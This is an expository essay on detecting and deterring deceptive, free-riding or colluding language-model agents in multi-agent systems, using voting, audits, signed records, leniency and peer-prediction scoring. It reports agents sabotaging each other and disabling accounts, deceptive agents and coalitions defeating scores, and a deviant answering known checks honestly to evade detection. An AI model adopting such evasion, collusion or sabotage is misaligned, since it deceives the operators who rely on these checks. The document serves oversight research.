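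Testing the agents on twenty questions with known answers helped more than any of these voting rules. Berti-Equille picked the agent that scored best and followed it alone. This gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the weighted vote. Five known answers were enough to beat the weighted vote on MMLU, while a set of school science questions took twenty.

Twenty questions are enough to tell strong agents from weak ones because the agents differed so much in accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time answers about 16 of the twenty correctly, and one that is right 46% of the time answers about 9, a gap that chance rarely closes. Following one strong agent also excludes the weak agents' votes, which a weighted vote still counts.

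Other uses of the labels were much less effective. Tuning the weighted vote with ten of them gave 67% on MMLU, worse than a setting chosen without labels. Entering known answers into the calculation hardly changed the results on the remaining questions.

Twenty labelled questions can be enough to identify a good agent, but they are too few to detect one that deviates only occasionally. Suppose an agent that would normally be right 80% of the time deliberately answers one question in ten wrongly. Its accuracy falls to 72%, so it averages 14.4 correct answers out of twenty instead of 16. Chance alone typically moves such a score by almost two questions, so the group can't distinguish this agent from an honest one that is slightly weaker. The labelled questions must also look like ordinary work, because a deviant that recognises them can answer them honestly and lie elsewhere.

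### Checking the answers on their merits

The group doesn't need known answers if someone can check the work. An agent can run the tests on the two patches, and the result doesn't depend on how many agents voted for each one. An argument is harder to check because the checker may be swayed by the number of agents that support it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that checks agents' reasoning only where it diverges. The system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Where the tree branches, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the better-supported branch, checking for faults such as arithmetic errors and unstated assumptions. In one example, it rejected a line of reasoning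 that mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes.

The researchers compared this with three other ways of choosing an answer. They separated cases where the majority was right from cases where it was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer.

| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, majority wrong | Contest maths, majority right | Contest maths, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
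| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full answers | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| A model solves the problem again | 77% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| Auditing the branches | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

Overruling a majority is risky because the majority is usually right. On the school problems, the auditor failed on about 3% of the cases that a vote would have got right and corrected 65% of those that a vote would have got wrong. It therefore beats a vote if the majority is wrong in more than about 4% of such cases. The model that judged full answers failed on 10% and corrected only 7%, so it would beat a vote only if the majority were wrong more than about 61% of the time.

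The auditor chooses between existing branches, so it can succeed only if at least one agent has found the right answer. It also depends on training with problems whose solutions are known, which is meant to teach it not to favour a branch just because many agents support it. A group may lack either of these. The agents in these tests were small models making honest mistakes, and a hostile agent could write more persuasive false reasoning.

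Sanctioning an agent based on an audit has an advantage over sanctioning it for being in the minority, because the audit identifies a particular step. The accused agent, or a person, can then check whether that step is wrong.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents stayed reliable when six of seven were malicious. In one test, a group of seven agents that could all talk to each other answered nine of ten school mathematics problems correctly. This seems to contradict the classical one-third limit on Byzantine agents.

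However, the malicious agents weren't trying to do harm. They had the same instruction to be helpful as the honest agent, but ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did much worse.

Even so, 63% of the agents' answers to the mathematics problems were right before any discussion. If the honest agent was always right, the other six were still right about 57% of the time. Since most answers were right, the group did not have a deviant majority in the sense that matters here.

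Questions about whether a request is safe to answer are a harder test, because only 27% of the first answers in the fully connected group were right. That group then reached the right decision in eight cases out of ten. Agents connected in a chain did so in two cases out of ten, and agents in a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre did so in one out of ten.

Zheng and colleagues then built a protocol that uses confidence scores. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour's score is higher, and the group picks the answer with the highest average score. In these runs, only the one honest agent started with the right answer, but the group ended with it every time. However, the scores came from a classifier that reads the agents' internal activations, and the researchers had trained it on answers already marked right or wrong, so the protocol relied on trusted labels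 from outside the group to favour the honest agent's answer.

Such a classifier also needs access to every agent's internals, which a hostile owner would be unlikely to grant. When agents stated their own confidence instead, the fully connected group answered only three of the ten safety questions correctly.

The classical limit still holds, because it applies to a different problem. A Byzantine general can't work out by reasoning alone whether the commander's order was "attack" or "retreat", whereas an agent can solve a mathematics problem alone and ignore everyone else. The classical limit also covers every strategy that traitors could use, while this experiment tested one very mild strategy. Zheng and colleagues show that a capable agent can sometimes persuade weaker ones to accept the right answer, but not that a group can withstand six agents that set out to deceive it.

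### When better-informed agents give way

An honest agent that knows the right answer also has to stick to it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all members shared favoured the worse option, but individual members also held private facts that should have tipped the decision towards the better one.

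Groups running Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. None of the agents lied. Anthropic compares the results with research on human groups, in which members don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others agree. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two further preprints in which conformity led models to accept incorrect answers.

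Trusting dissenters more would help agents with the job candidates, but it would also make them easier to deceive. An agent that believed every dissenter would do worse in another experiment, in which Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At the highest rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

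The agent needs a reason to trust one dissenter over another, such as a document it can open or a test it can run. A group could also have each member write down its facts before anyone states a preference, so that private information is shared before a consensus forms, though Anthropic did not test this.

### Signed records

Some misconduct leaves evidence that no vote can overturn. Suppose an agent signs "all tests passed" for the planner and "two tests failed" for the reviewer, both about the same version of the program. A single honest agent that holds both signed messages can prove that the sender lied, even if a hundred deviants deny it.

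Evidence that an agent signed two contradictory statements keeps false positives close to zero, whatever the share of deviants. An honest agent has no reason to sign both, although a software fault or a stolen key could make it appear to have done so. Some blockchains use such evidence to punish the computers that run them. On Ethereum, a computer that signs two different blocks for the same position in the chain loses part of its deposit, and anyone who notices can submit the two signatures as proof.

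Signatures help with other lies if someone can check the claim later. If an agent signs a statement that a particular version of the program passes its tests, anyone can rerun the tests to see whether the statement was true, and the agent can't deny having made it.

Silence is harder to prove, because an agent that withheld a message looks the same as one whose message got lost. If the deviant majority also decides on penalties, it can ignore even proof such as two contradictory signatures. The honest agents therefore need to take the evidence to someone outside the group, usually the operator.

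### Rewarding insiders who confess

Members of a coalition know who else belongs to it, so an operator can offer them a reason to report the others. Competition authorities do this with cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a group of European truck manufacturers that coordinated their prices for years. One of them, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. The European Commission fined the others a total of 2.93 billion euros.

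Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for AI agents that report their own coalition. The first member to report, with logs to support the claim, would escape punishment, and members who report later would get smaller reductions in punishment. An operator could also pay a bounty once someone has verified the report.

To see how this changes a member's choice, let g be what it gains if the coalition survives, F the penalty if another member confesses, and B the bounty for confessing first. If the member thinks that another will confess with probability r, staying silent is worth (1 − r)g − rF on average. Confessing is worth B, assuming that the member gets there first. It should confess when

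B > (1 − r)g − rF.

With a gain of 5, a penalty of 12.5 and no bounty, a coalition member should confess if it thinks the chance that someone else will confess is above about 29%. A bounty of 2 lowers this threshold to about 17%. Each member also knows that the others are making the same calculation, which makes silence even riskier. So leniency can break up a coalition that no outsider has noticed, if its members distrust each other enough.

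Copies of one model may not distrust each other in this way. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. A coalition of copies might likewise all confess at once, or all stay silent because each expects the others to.

Idowu and colleagues also point to difficulties that don't arise with human cartels. A manager who fixes prices knows it, but agents may learn to collude through training without representing it as collusion, and then they have nothing to confess. An operator can restart or copy an agent under a new name, so threats of future punishment are less of a deterrent. Agents could also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or punish a member that has confessed.

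Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals on language-model agents. One design they describe, by Banerjee, is meant to keep rewards from becoming a source of income. It guarantees the revenue of the first pricing program that undercuts a cartel, but only if the others retaliate by cutting their own prices. If the guarantee works as intended, programs have no reason to keep prices high and the operator never pays.

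### Leaving the group

If honest agents can't convince anyone, they may still be able to leave, which requires less evidence than a sanction. In the example with two patches, an outsider can't tell which side is lying, but each honest agent knows its own report is honest. The two that found B to be right can keep working together without proving anything to the other three.

Whether contributors gain by leaving depends on what the group produces. In the earlier public goods game with five agents, each agent receives an equal share of 2.5 times the pool. If three agents free-ride, the two contributors end with 10 points each and the free-riders with 20. If the contributors leave and play the same game on their own, their 20 points grow to 50 and each ends with 25. The three free-riders end with 10 each because nobody is contributing to their pool.

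That calculation assumes that the pool still grows by a factor of 2.5 in the smaller group, which makes sense if the members divide the proceeds, as with money. A test suite is different, because one agent's use of it takes nothing away from the others. If each point of work on the tests is worth half a point to every user, the two contributors get 10 points each whether they leave or stay, so leaving only deprives the free-riders of their benefit.

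The deviants can also claim to be the honest ones. People who relied on the original group then face two groups with different answers and need some trusted information to choose between them. Charikar and colleagues' method leaves its users with a similar choice, because it returns a short list of candidates.

An agent may also be wrong to think that it belongs to an honest minority. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disabled the others' accounts. None of the agents was a deviant in the sense of breaking its instructions.

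Agents that work for one operator on one shared system usually can't leave. For them, the nearest equivalent to leaving is to stop work and call in a person. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents themselves stopped work, cleaned up the code they had used against each other, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to decide.

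## How can answers be judged when nobody knows the right one?

Suppose a firm has AI agents review design proposals. Each agent marks a proposal "good" or "bad" and explains why. The firm has no list of right answers, and asking an expert about every proposal would cost too much. An agent that marks every proposal "good" without reading it is a free-rider, but nobody can show that any particular mark is wrong.

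Forecasts raise the same problem until the event happens. Essays and research plans may never have a right answer. Two honest agents also rarely write the same words, so the group can't just look for the answer that doesn't match. Peer prediction, a family of methods for such cases, scores a report by how much it helps predict other agents' reports.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two agents whenever their judgments match. Suppose half the proposals are good, and an agent that reads carefully judges 80% of them correctly. If agents make their mistakes independently, two careful agents are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of proposals. Two agents that always say "good" agree on every proposal, so they earn more without reading any.

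Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that two agents would reach anyway:

score = agreement on the same task − agreement across different tasks

For example, agents A and B both review proposal 1, A also reviews proposal 2, and B also reviews proposal 3. A gains a point if their marks on proposal 1 match, and loses a point if its mark on proposal 2 matches B's mark on proposal 3.

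Two careful agents match on different proposals half the time, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two agents that always say "good" match every time, both on the same proposal and on different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that tosses a coin, even a biased one, also scores 0 on average, because the toss doesn't depend on the proposal.

If the two agents are right with probabilities a and b, and a share h of the proposals is good, the average score is

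2(2a − 1)(2b − 1)h(1 − h).

If both agents are right 80% of the time and 90% of proposals are good, this score falls from 0.18 to about 0.065. Honest reviewing therefore scores lowest when bad proposals are rare, which may be when the firm most needs someone to find them. An agent's score also depends on its peer. In the original example, a careful agent scores only 0.06 if its peer is right 60% of the time, so a low score may reflect the peer's poor work.

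### When effort pays

Suppose careful reading costs an agent c per proposal, the firm pays β for each point of score, and a share x of the agent's peers read carefully. Careful reading then earns the agent 0.18βx − c on average, while careless marking earns 0. Effort pays when

β > c / (0.18x).

If all the peers read carefully, the firm has to pay more than about 5.6c per point. If half of them do, it has to pay more than 11c. If none do, no payment is high enough, because a careful agent can agree with the others only by chance. A group in which everyone is careless is therefore stable.

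Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if agents treat all their tasks alike, no equilibrium has a higher reward than the one in which everyone works and reports truthfully. An equilibrium is a situation in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The equilibrium in which everyone is careless has a lower reward. They also prove that a few trusted agents who always work and report truthfully can rule out the careless equilibrium. The scoring rule works even if these agents are not identified.

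The firm can make the trusted share as small as it likes if it raises the payment. If one comparison in ten is with a trusted agent and everyone else is careless, x is 0.1 and β must exceed about 56c. A payment that large may be practical if the reward is only a number used in training, but not if it comes out of a budget.

The scores are also noisy. A single comparison gives −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is large compared with an average of 0.18. An honest agent needs about 60 reviews before its average score is typically two standard errors above zero, so a group that punished low scorers after ten reviews would punish many honest agents.

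### More answers and fewer tasks

On a five-point scale, a 4 from one reviewer and a 5 from another may reflect the same opinion. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the method to such scales by learning which pairs of answers occur together on the same task more often than chance would produce, and counting those pairs as agreement. Under this rule, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than truthful reporting, and reporting without looking at the task always gives a lower one.

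Another approach uses a table of how often each pair of answers occurs. For two careful reviewers in the original example, it looks like this:

| | B says "good" | B says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "good" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A says "bad" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. Here it is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.09. If both agents always say "good", the top-left cell is 1, the others are 0, and the determinant is 0. It is also 0 if only one of them always says "good", because that agent's answers carry no information about the other's.

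If A reads only half of its proposals and says "good" to the rest, the determinant falls by half, to 0.045. Distorting a report always multiplies the determinant by a factor between −1 and 1, whatever the other agent does. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), by Yuqing Kong, uses this property to guarantee that truthful reporting is a best choice regardless of how the others behave.

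The mechanism splits the tasks into two batches, calculates a determinant from the counts in each, and multiplies the two determinants. With two tasks per batch, careful reviewers earn 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.032, on average. An agent that reads only half of its proposals earns a quarter of that, because this halves both determinants on average. The mechanism needs 2C tasks for C possible answers, so four tasks are enough when the possible answers are "good" and "bad".

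Scores based on mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, don't have this advantage. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of tasks gives an exactly unbiased estimate of mutual information. However, four tasks are enough only to make the payment right on average, not to tell whether a particular agent did its work.

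The guarantee is also weaker when the work takes effort. An honest agent whose peers all always say "good" earns nothing, just like a lazy one, but has spent effort reading the proposal.

### Scoring written answers

For written answers, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. Their method has three roles. The source is the agent under evaluation, the target is another agent that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer. The source receives

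log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

where Pr(target) is the probability the expert gives the target's answer before reading the source's, and Pr(target | source) is the probability afterwards. If the source's answer raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69.

In the design proposal example, an expert that knows how the agents behave initially gives the target's mark a 50% chance. After reading a careful source's mark, the expert gives the target's mark a 68% chance of being the same and a 32% chance of being the opposite. The source gains 0.31 when the marks match and loses 0.45 when they don't, for an average of about 0.07. A source that always says "good" doesn't change the expert's prediction, so it scores 0.

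Each agent takes a turn as source and as target with every other agent, and a system can use several experts. Targets receive no reward for that role, but agents don't know which role they are playing when they answer. The method can also reward experts for accurate probabilities, although Qiu and colleagues did not do this in their experiments.

One theorem shows that honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. It assumes that all agents and experts share a prior, which means they start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Models trained on different data don't meet this condition, so a second theorem instead assumes a large and varied pool of agents and experts drawn from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning an agent can gain only a little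 by lying.

The theorem's guarantee may require a very large pool. Suppose the beliefs differ by moderate amounts (both of the theorem's measures of variation are 1), the questions are yes-or-no, and the tolerated gain from lying is 0.1. For 95% certainty, the formula requires about 1,300 agents and as many experts. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may do well. But the theorem provides little support for the groups of four agents and one expert that the researchers used in many of their experiments.

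### What the language-model experiments found

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the answers directly.

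Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could separate honest agents from agents told to deceive. A model acting as a direct judge did worse than chance when the agents were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the agents were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source because it can't solve the problem alone, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and loses more points.

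This is encouraging for groups whose members are stronger than any available judge, but it also means a stronger expert can make the results worse. Scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one.

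The honest agent outscored its deceptive copy on more than half of the questions in most pairings of expert and agents, but the share ranged from 44% to 81%. Even with the best pairing, a group that fined the lower scorer on each question would fine the honest agent about a fifth of the time. Averages over many questions should be much more reliable if the honest agent usually scores higher.

The method worked best on subjects that call for structured reasoning. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers used questions with known answers so that they could check the results. These tests don't show how well the scores would track the quality of a design review.

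### Scoring reviews

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues had already tested a similar score on reviews in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024). They measure how much one review of a document helps a language model predict another review of it. A model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, because otherwise one review might help predict the other merely by using the same phrases.

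The researchers compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The correlation was 0.30 without the rewriting and 0.43 with it. It rose to 0.48 when the predicting model also received a short summary of the proposal, so that a review earned credit only for what it added to the summary. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly gave a higher correlation, 0.54.

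But GPT-4o's grades were easier to fool than the peer-prediction score. For 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, Xu and colleagues replaced a human review with one a model had written from the abstract alone. GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.7 standard deviations. The peer-prediction score fell by 0.6 when the predicting model had the abstract, and by only 0.2 when it didn't. Adding meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's grades, but not the peer-prediction score.

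A group would want to catch reviewers that free-ride by reading only the abstract. An operator could use a peer-prediction score to look for them and a direct judge to assess ordinary reviews, although the study didn't test this combination.

### Paying a panel of judges

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant to a panel of language models. One model, the generator, answers a question, and several others, the discriminators, each label the answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator's reward depends on the determinants of its joint tables with the others. Over ten rounds, it shifts its labels in the direction that raises its reward. The panel's majority vote then guides the generator. The models' weights do not change.

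With three discriminators of about 7 billion parameters, the panel's majority answer was right on 71% of MMLU questions, compared with 60% for the best alternative, and on 87% of a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 78%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The weakest discriminator's accuracy on MMLU rose from 42% to 69%, and all three discriminators ended within a percentage point of each other. This suggests that they moved towards a common view, which happened to be more accurate than their separate views. The results show that the procedure can combine weak judgments, but not that it deters free-riders, because no discriminator in these experiments was trying to lie or save effort.

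The proof that truthful labels earn the highest reward assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the models run separately, but such models still tend to make the same mistakes.

### When agents share a cheap signal

Agents can agree about a proposal without reading it. Suppose they all say "good" when the title has an even number of letters and "bad" otherwise. If half of the titles have an even number, two agents' ratings always match when they rate the same proposal and match half the time when they rate different ones. The table shows what two such agents earn under each scoring rule.

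| What both agents do | Simple agreement | Minus cross-task agreement | Determinant | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report truthfully | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read carefully and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Judge by the title's length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

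If all the agents report the opposite of the truth, they earn as much as they would by reporting honestly, but they have to do the same work. An agent that does this alone earns less under three of these rules. Under Kong's mechanism it earns the same, because both determinants change sign, which leaves their product unchanged. The title rule is a more serious problem because it earns more than honest reading and takes no effort.

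Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that scoring rules can't distinguish reports of a proposal's quality from reports of something irrelevant that all the agents can see, if the rules use only the agents' reports and don't depend on knowing in advance how honest reports are related. For any such rule, there are situations in which reporting the irrelevant signal scores at least as well. If careful reading also takes effort, every agent then prefers the irrelevant signal.

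Agents may still fail to find such a signal or agree to use it. Gao and colleagues describe mixed results with people, who reported truthfully in several experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose not telling agents who their peers are, which makes it harder for them to arrange a rule. That may help less with copies of one model, which could settle on the same shortcut without communicating.

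If the operator knows which low-effort signal agents are using, it can remove their advantage by comparing only tasks on which that signal is the same. Among proposals with even titles, agents that judge by title always say "good", so they agree equally often on the same proposal and on different ones. Their score falls to 0, while careful readers still score 0.18.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to detect people who copy a language model's answers instead of giving their own opinions. The employer generates its own answers with a language model and compares workers only across questions that received the same model answer. The experiment with reviews applies the same principle by giving the predicting model a paper's abstract.

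After this adjustment, human answers in two datasets of subjective judgments remained more strongly related to each other than model answers did, provided that the employer used the same model as the cheats. This difference is enough to detect workers who copy the model or answer at random on some of their questions. But separate answers from one model usually remained somewhat related too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching more elaborate cheating, in which workers do the task and then mix their own answers with the model's, may require substantial checking against known answers.

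The repair also depends on guessing what the agents have coordinated on. For example, comparing proposals that received the same answer from a language model does not address agents that judge proposals by title length.

### Coalitions and copies

A coalition can also agree on false answers. In one test by Qiu and colleagues with four agents, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave honest agents higher scores when one agent was deceptive, but gave deceptive agents higher scores when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, honest agents usually still scored higher when two agents were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover an agent that lies alone, but a deceptive majority can make its false answers as predictable as true ones.

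Copies of one model can score higher than an independent agent without colluding. Suppose seven agents each judge 80% of proposals correctly. Six run on the same model and make identical mistakes, while the seventh makes mistakes independently. The copies always agree with each other, so comparing any two gives each a score of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Comparing a copy with the seventh agent gives 0.18. The copies therefore average about 0.45 and the independent agent 0.18, although all seven are equally accurate and honest. A group that punishes the lowest scorer would punish the only agent whose answers could reveal the copies' mistakes.

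The same problem affects scores for written reviews. Xu and colleagues warn that their method may rank one model highest if every reviewer submits text from that model, and they say the comparison reviews need to include original human material.

Samples from one model can still help reveal what that model believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to stop a model from changing its answers to please users. They drew 64 responses per question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how common the answers would be. They scored the responses with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards accurate predictions and, like the surprisingly popular rule, answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of responses give an answer and the group predicted 20%, that answer earns log 2, or about 0.69,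 before the reward for prediction is added.

After training, the model changed its answer to 4% of test questions in response to a user's opinion, down from 23%. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no answer key, but the gain in accuracy depended on the model already being able to answer most questions correctly. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the method reveals the model's own belief, which may be wrong.

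Unanimous answers with matching predictions earn zero in this system. Every response then has the same reward, so training no longer changes the model. Two of the researchers' training runs reached this state.

### Checking some answers against the truth

It is usually possible to check a few answers, even when nobody can check them all. The firm could have a trusted expert review a random share p of the proposals, score agents against the expert's judgment on those, and pay a flat amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare this with a scheme that uses the same checks but pays for the unchecked proposals by peer prediction.

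In the running example, suppose the expert is always right. A careful agent agrees with the expert 80% of the time on the same proposal and half the time on different ones, so it scores 0.30 on a checked proposal. An agent that judges by title scores 0. With flat pay for the rest, careful reading pays when

p × 0.30β ≥ c.

If β is 10c, the firm has to check a third of the proposals. Careful reading is then a best choice whatever the other agents do.

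If the firm uses peer prediction for the rest, agents that judge by title earn 0.50 on each unchecked proposal, while careful agents earn 0.18. For careful reading to be at least as attractive to the group as the title rule, the checks have to make up the difference:

p × 0.30β − c ≥ (1 − p) × 0.32β.

With β again at 10c, the firm has to check at least 68% of the proposals, about twice as many. Peer prediction increases the need for checks because, unlike flat pay, it pays the agents to coordinate on titles. Gao and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the flat-pay scheme never needs more checks than the peer-prediction scheme, and they show that this result covers all the suitable mechanisms they knew of.

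*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this comparison leaves out the cost of the rewards. An operator can make rare checks effective by punishing bad work severely, but many systems can't pay less than zero. The paper therefore compares methods by how much an operator must spend to sustain a given level of effort. It cites earlier simulations in which peer prediction was about as sensitive to effort as checking 20% of tasks, provided the agents were already working fairly hard.

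The two results are compatible because they cover different dangers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents report what they find, so an agent can reduce its effort but can't switch to reading titles. Under that assumption, peer prediction can keep an honest group working. Gao and colleagues allow the whole group to switch, and peer prediction may make switching more attractive. An operator that runs many copies of one model should probably worry more about a group-wide switch, since the copies are likely to find the same shortcut.

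An operator could also use peer-prediction scores to decide whose work to check, and base any penalty on what the check finds. An honest agent with a low score would then be inspected but not penalized. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on the agents' reports, but leave the analysis to later work. But agents that coordinate on titles would get high scores, so the operator would still need to check some high scorers at random.

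## Who is slacking when only the joint result can be seen?

In many teams, each agent does a different job. For example, one plans a feature, another writes the code and a third writes the tests, and the operator sees only whether the finished feature works. If it doesn't, any of the three may have done poor work. The operator can't compare their outputs, and peer prediction doesn't help because it needs several agents to report on the same thing.

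### Why sharing the output fails

Suppose two agents build a product together. Each agent's effort adds 10 to the product's value and costs that agent 7, and they share the value equally. If both work, each receives 10 and ends with 3. If one stops working, the value falls to 10 and each receives 5, so the idle agent ends with 5 and the other with −2. Each agent gains 2 by slacking, whatever the other does, so neither works and both end with 0.

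An unequal split doesn't solve this. To keep either agent working, its pay has to fall by at least 7 when the value drops from 20 to 10. Since nobody can tell which agent slacked, both cuts must apply whenever the value drops. Together they come to at least 14, but the team has only 10 less to share out.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this. If a team always shares out its whole output, and pay can depend only on that output, no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof for agents that can vary their effort by small amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs an agent as much as it adds to the output. Suppose an agent withholds it, saving 1 and lowering the output by 1. To deter all n agents from doing this, the team would have to cut each agent's pay by 1, or n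 in total. But it shares out its whole output, so total pay falls by only 1.

Agents may still do some work under the theorem. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the output, and an effort of a units costs the agent a²/2. The efficient level is then one unit per agent. If n agents share the output equally, each gets back only 1/n of what it adds, so it stops at 1/n units. In a team of five, each agent puts in a fifth of the efficient effort, and the team's total gain after costs falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

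All this applies when agents divide something scarce, such as credits or machine time. Training rewards aren't scarce, so a developer can give each agent the full value of the product instead of half. In the two-agent example, an agent that slacks then loses 10 and saves 7.

### Withholding a group bonus

If the agents' pay has to come from what they produce, the team can restore the incentive to work by paying out less when the result is poor. For example, an operator could pay each agent 9 if the product's value reaches 20, and nothing otherwise. If its partner works, an agent ends with 2 if it works too and 0 if it slacks. Border notes that many such schemes exist under the theorem's assumptions.

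If the rest of the team works, an agent loses the bonus if and only if it slacks. In the deterrence condition, p (the chance of punishing a deviant) is then 1 and q (the chance of punishing an honest agent) is 0. If another member slacks, the agent loses the bonus whether or not it works, so the threat of losing it cannot deter slacking, however large the bonus. A team in which everyone slacks is therefore also stable.

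The bonus scheme penalizes innocent members. If one of the two agents slacks or makes an honest mistake, the other has spent 7 and gets nothing. In a team of ten agents that each complete their part correctly 95% of the time, at least one makes a mistake 40% of the time even if everyone works. The bonus then has to be about 1.7 times the cost of the effort to make working worthwhile.

The threat may also not be credible. Once a product worth 10 exists, both agents would rather share it than throw it away. Holmstrom proposes bringing in an outsider, such as an owner, who keeps whatever the team forfeits. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, object that the outsider may then bribe an agent to slack. In the example, the outsider keeps 2 if both agents work and 10 if one slacks. By paying one agent 3 to slack, the outsider would end up with 7 instead of 2, and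 the bribed agent with 3 instead of 2. An operator that wants the product itself has less reason to offer such a bribe, and it can withhold points while still using the half-finished work.

In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) studied penalties that keep all the money in the team. Under a "scapegoat" contract, if the result is poor, one randomly chosen member pays a fine, which the others share. Under a "massacre", everyone pays except one random member, who collects everything. A slacker's average pay is still an equal share of what the team produced, so these contracts deter only agents that dislike risk. Rasmusen proves that if any contract of this kind can sustain efficient effort, the massacre can, because it is the riskiest gamble. The team could make the random choice after the work is done but before anyone sees the result, when only an agent that slacked has a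 reason to object.

In a team of five with one slacker, a randomly chosen scapegoat is innocent four times out of five. It is also unclear whether language-model agents dislike risk in the way the proof requires, so an operator might punish innocent agents without deterring anyone from slacking.

### Measuring an agent by its absence

Instead of punishing the whole team, the operator can estimate what each agent contributed by asking what would have happened without it. The standard measure is

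difference reward = team's result − team's result without the agent's contribution.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) explains that the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents' activity. Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, any action that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's result, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes.

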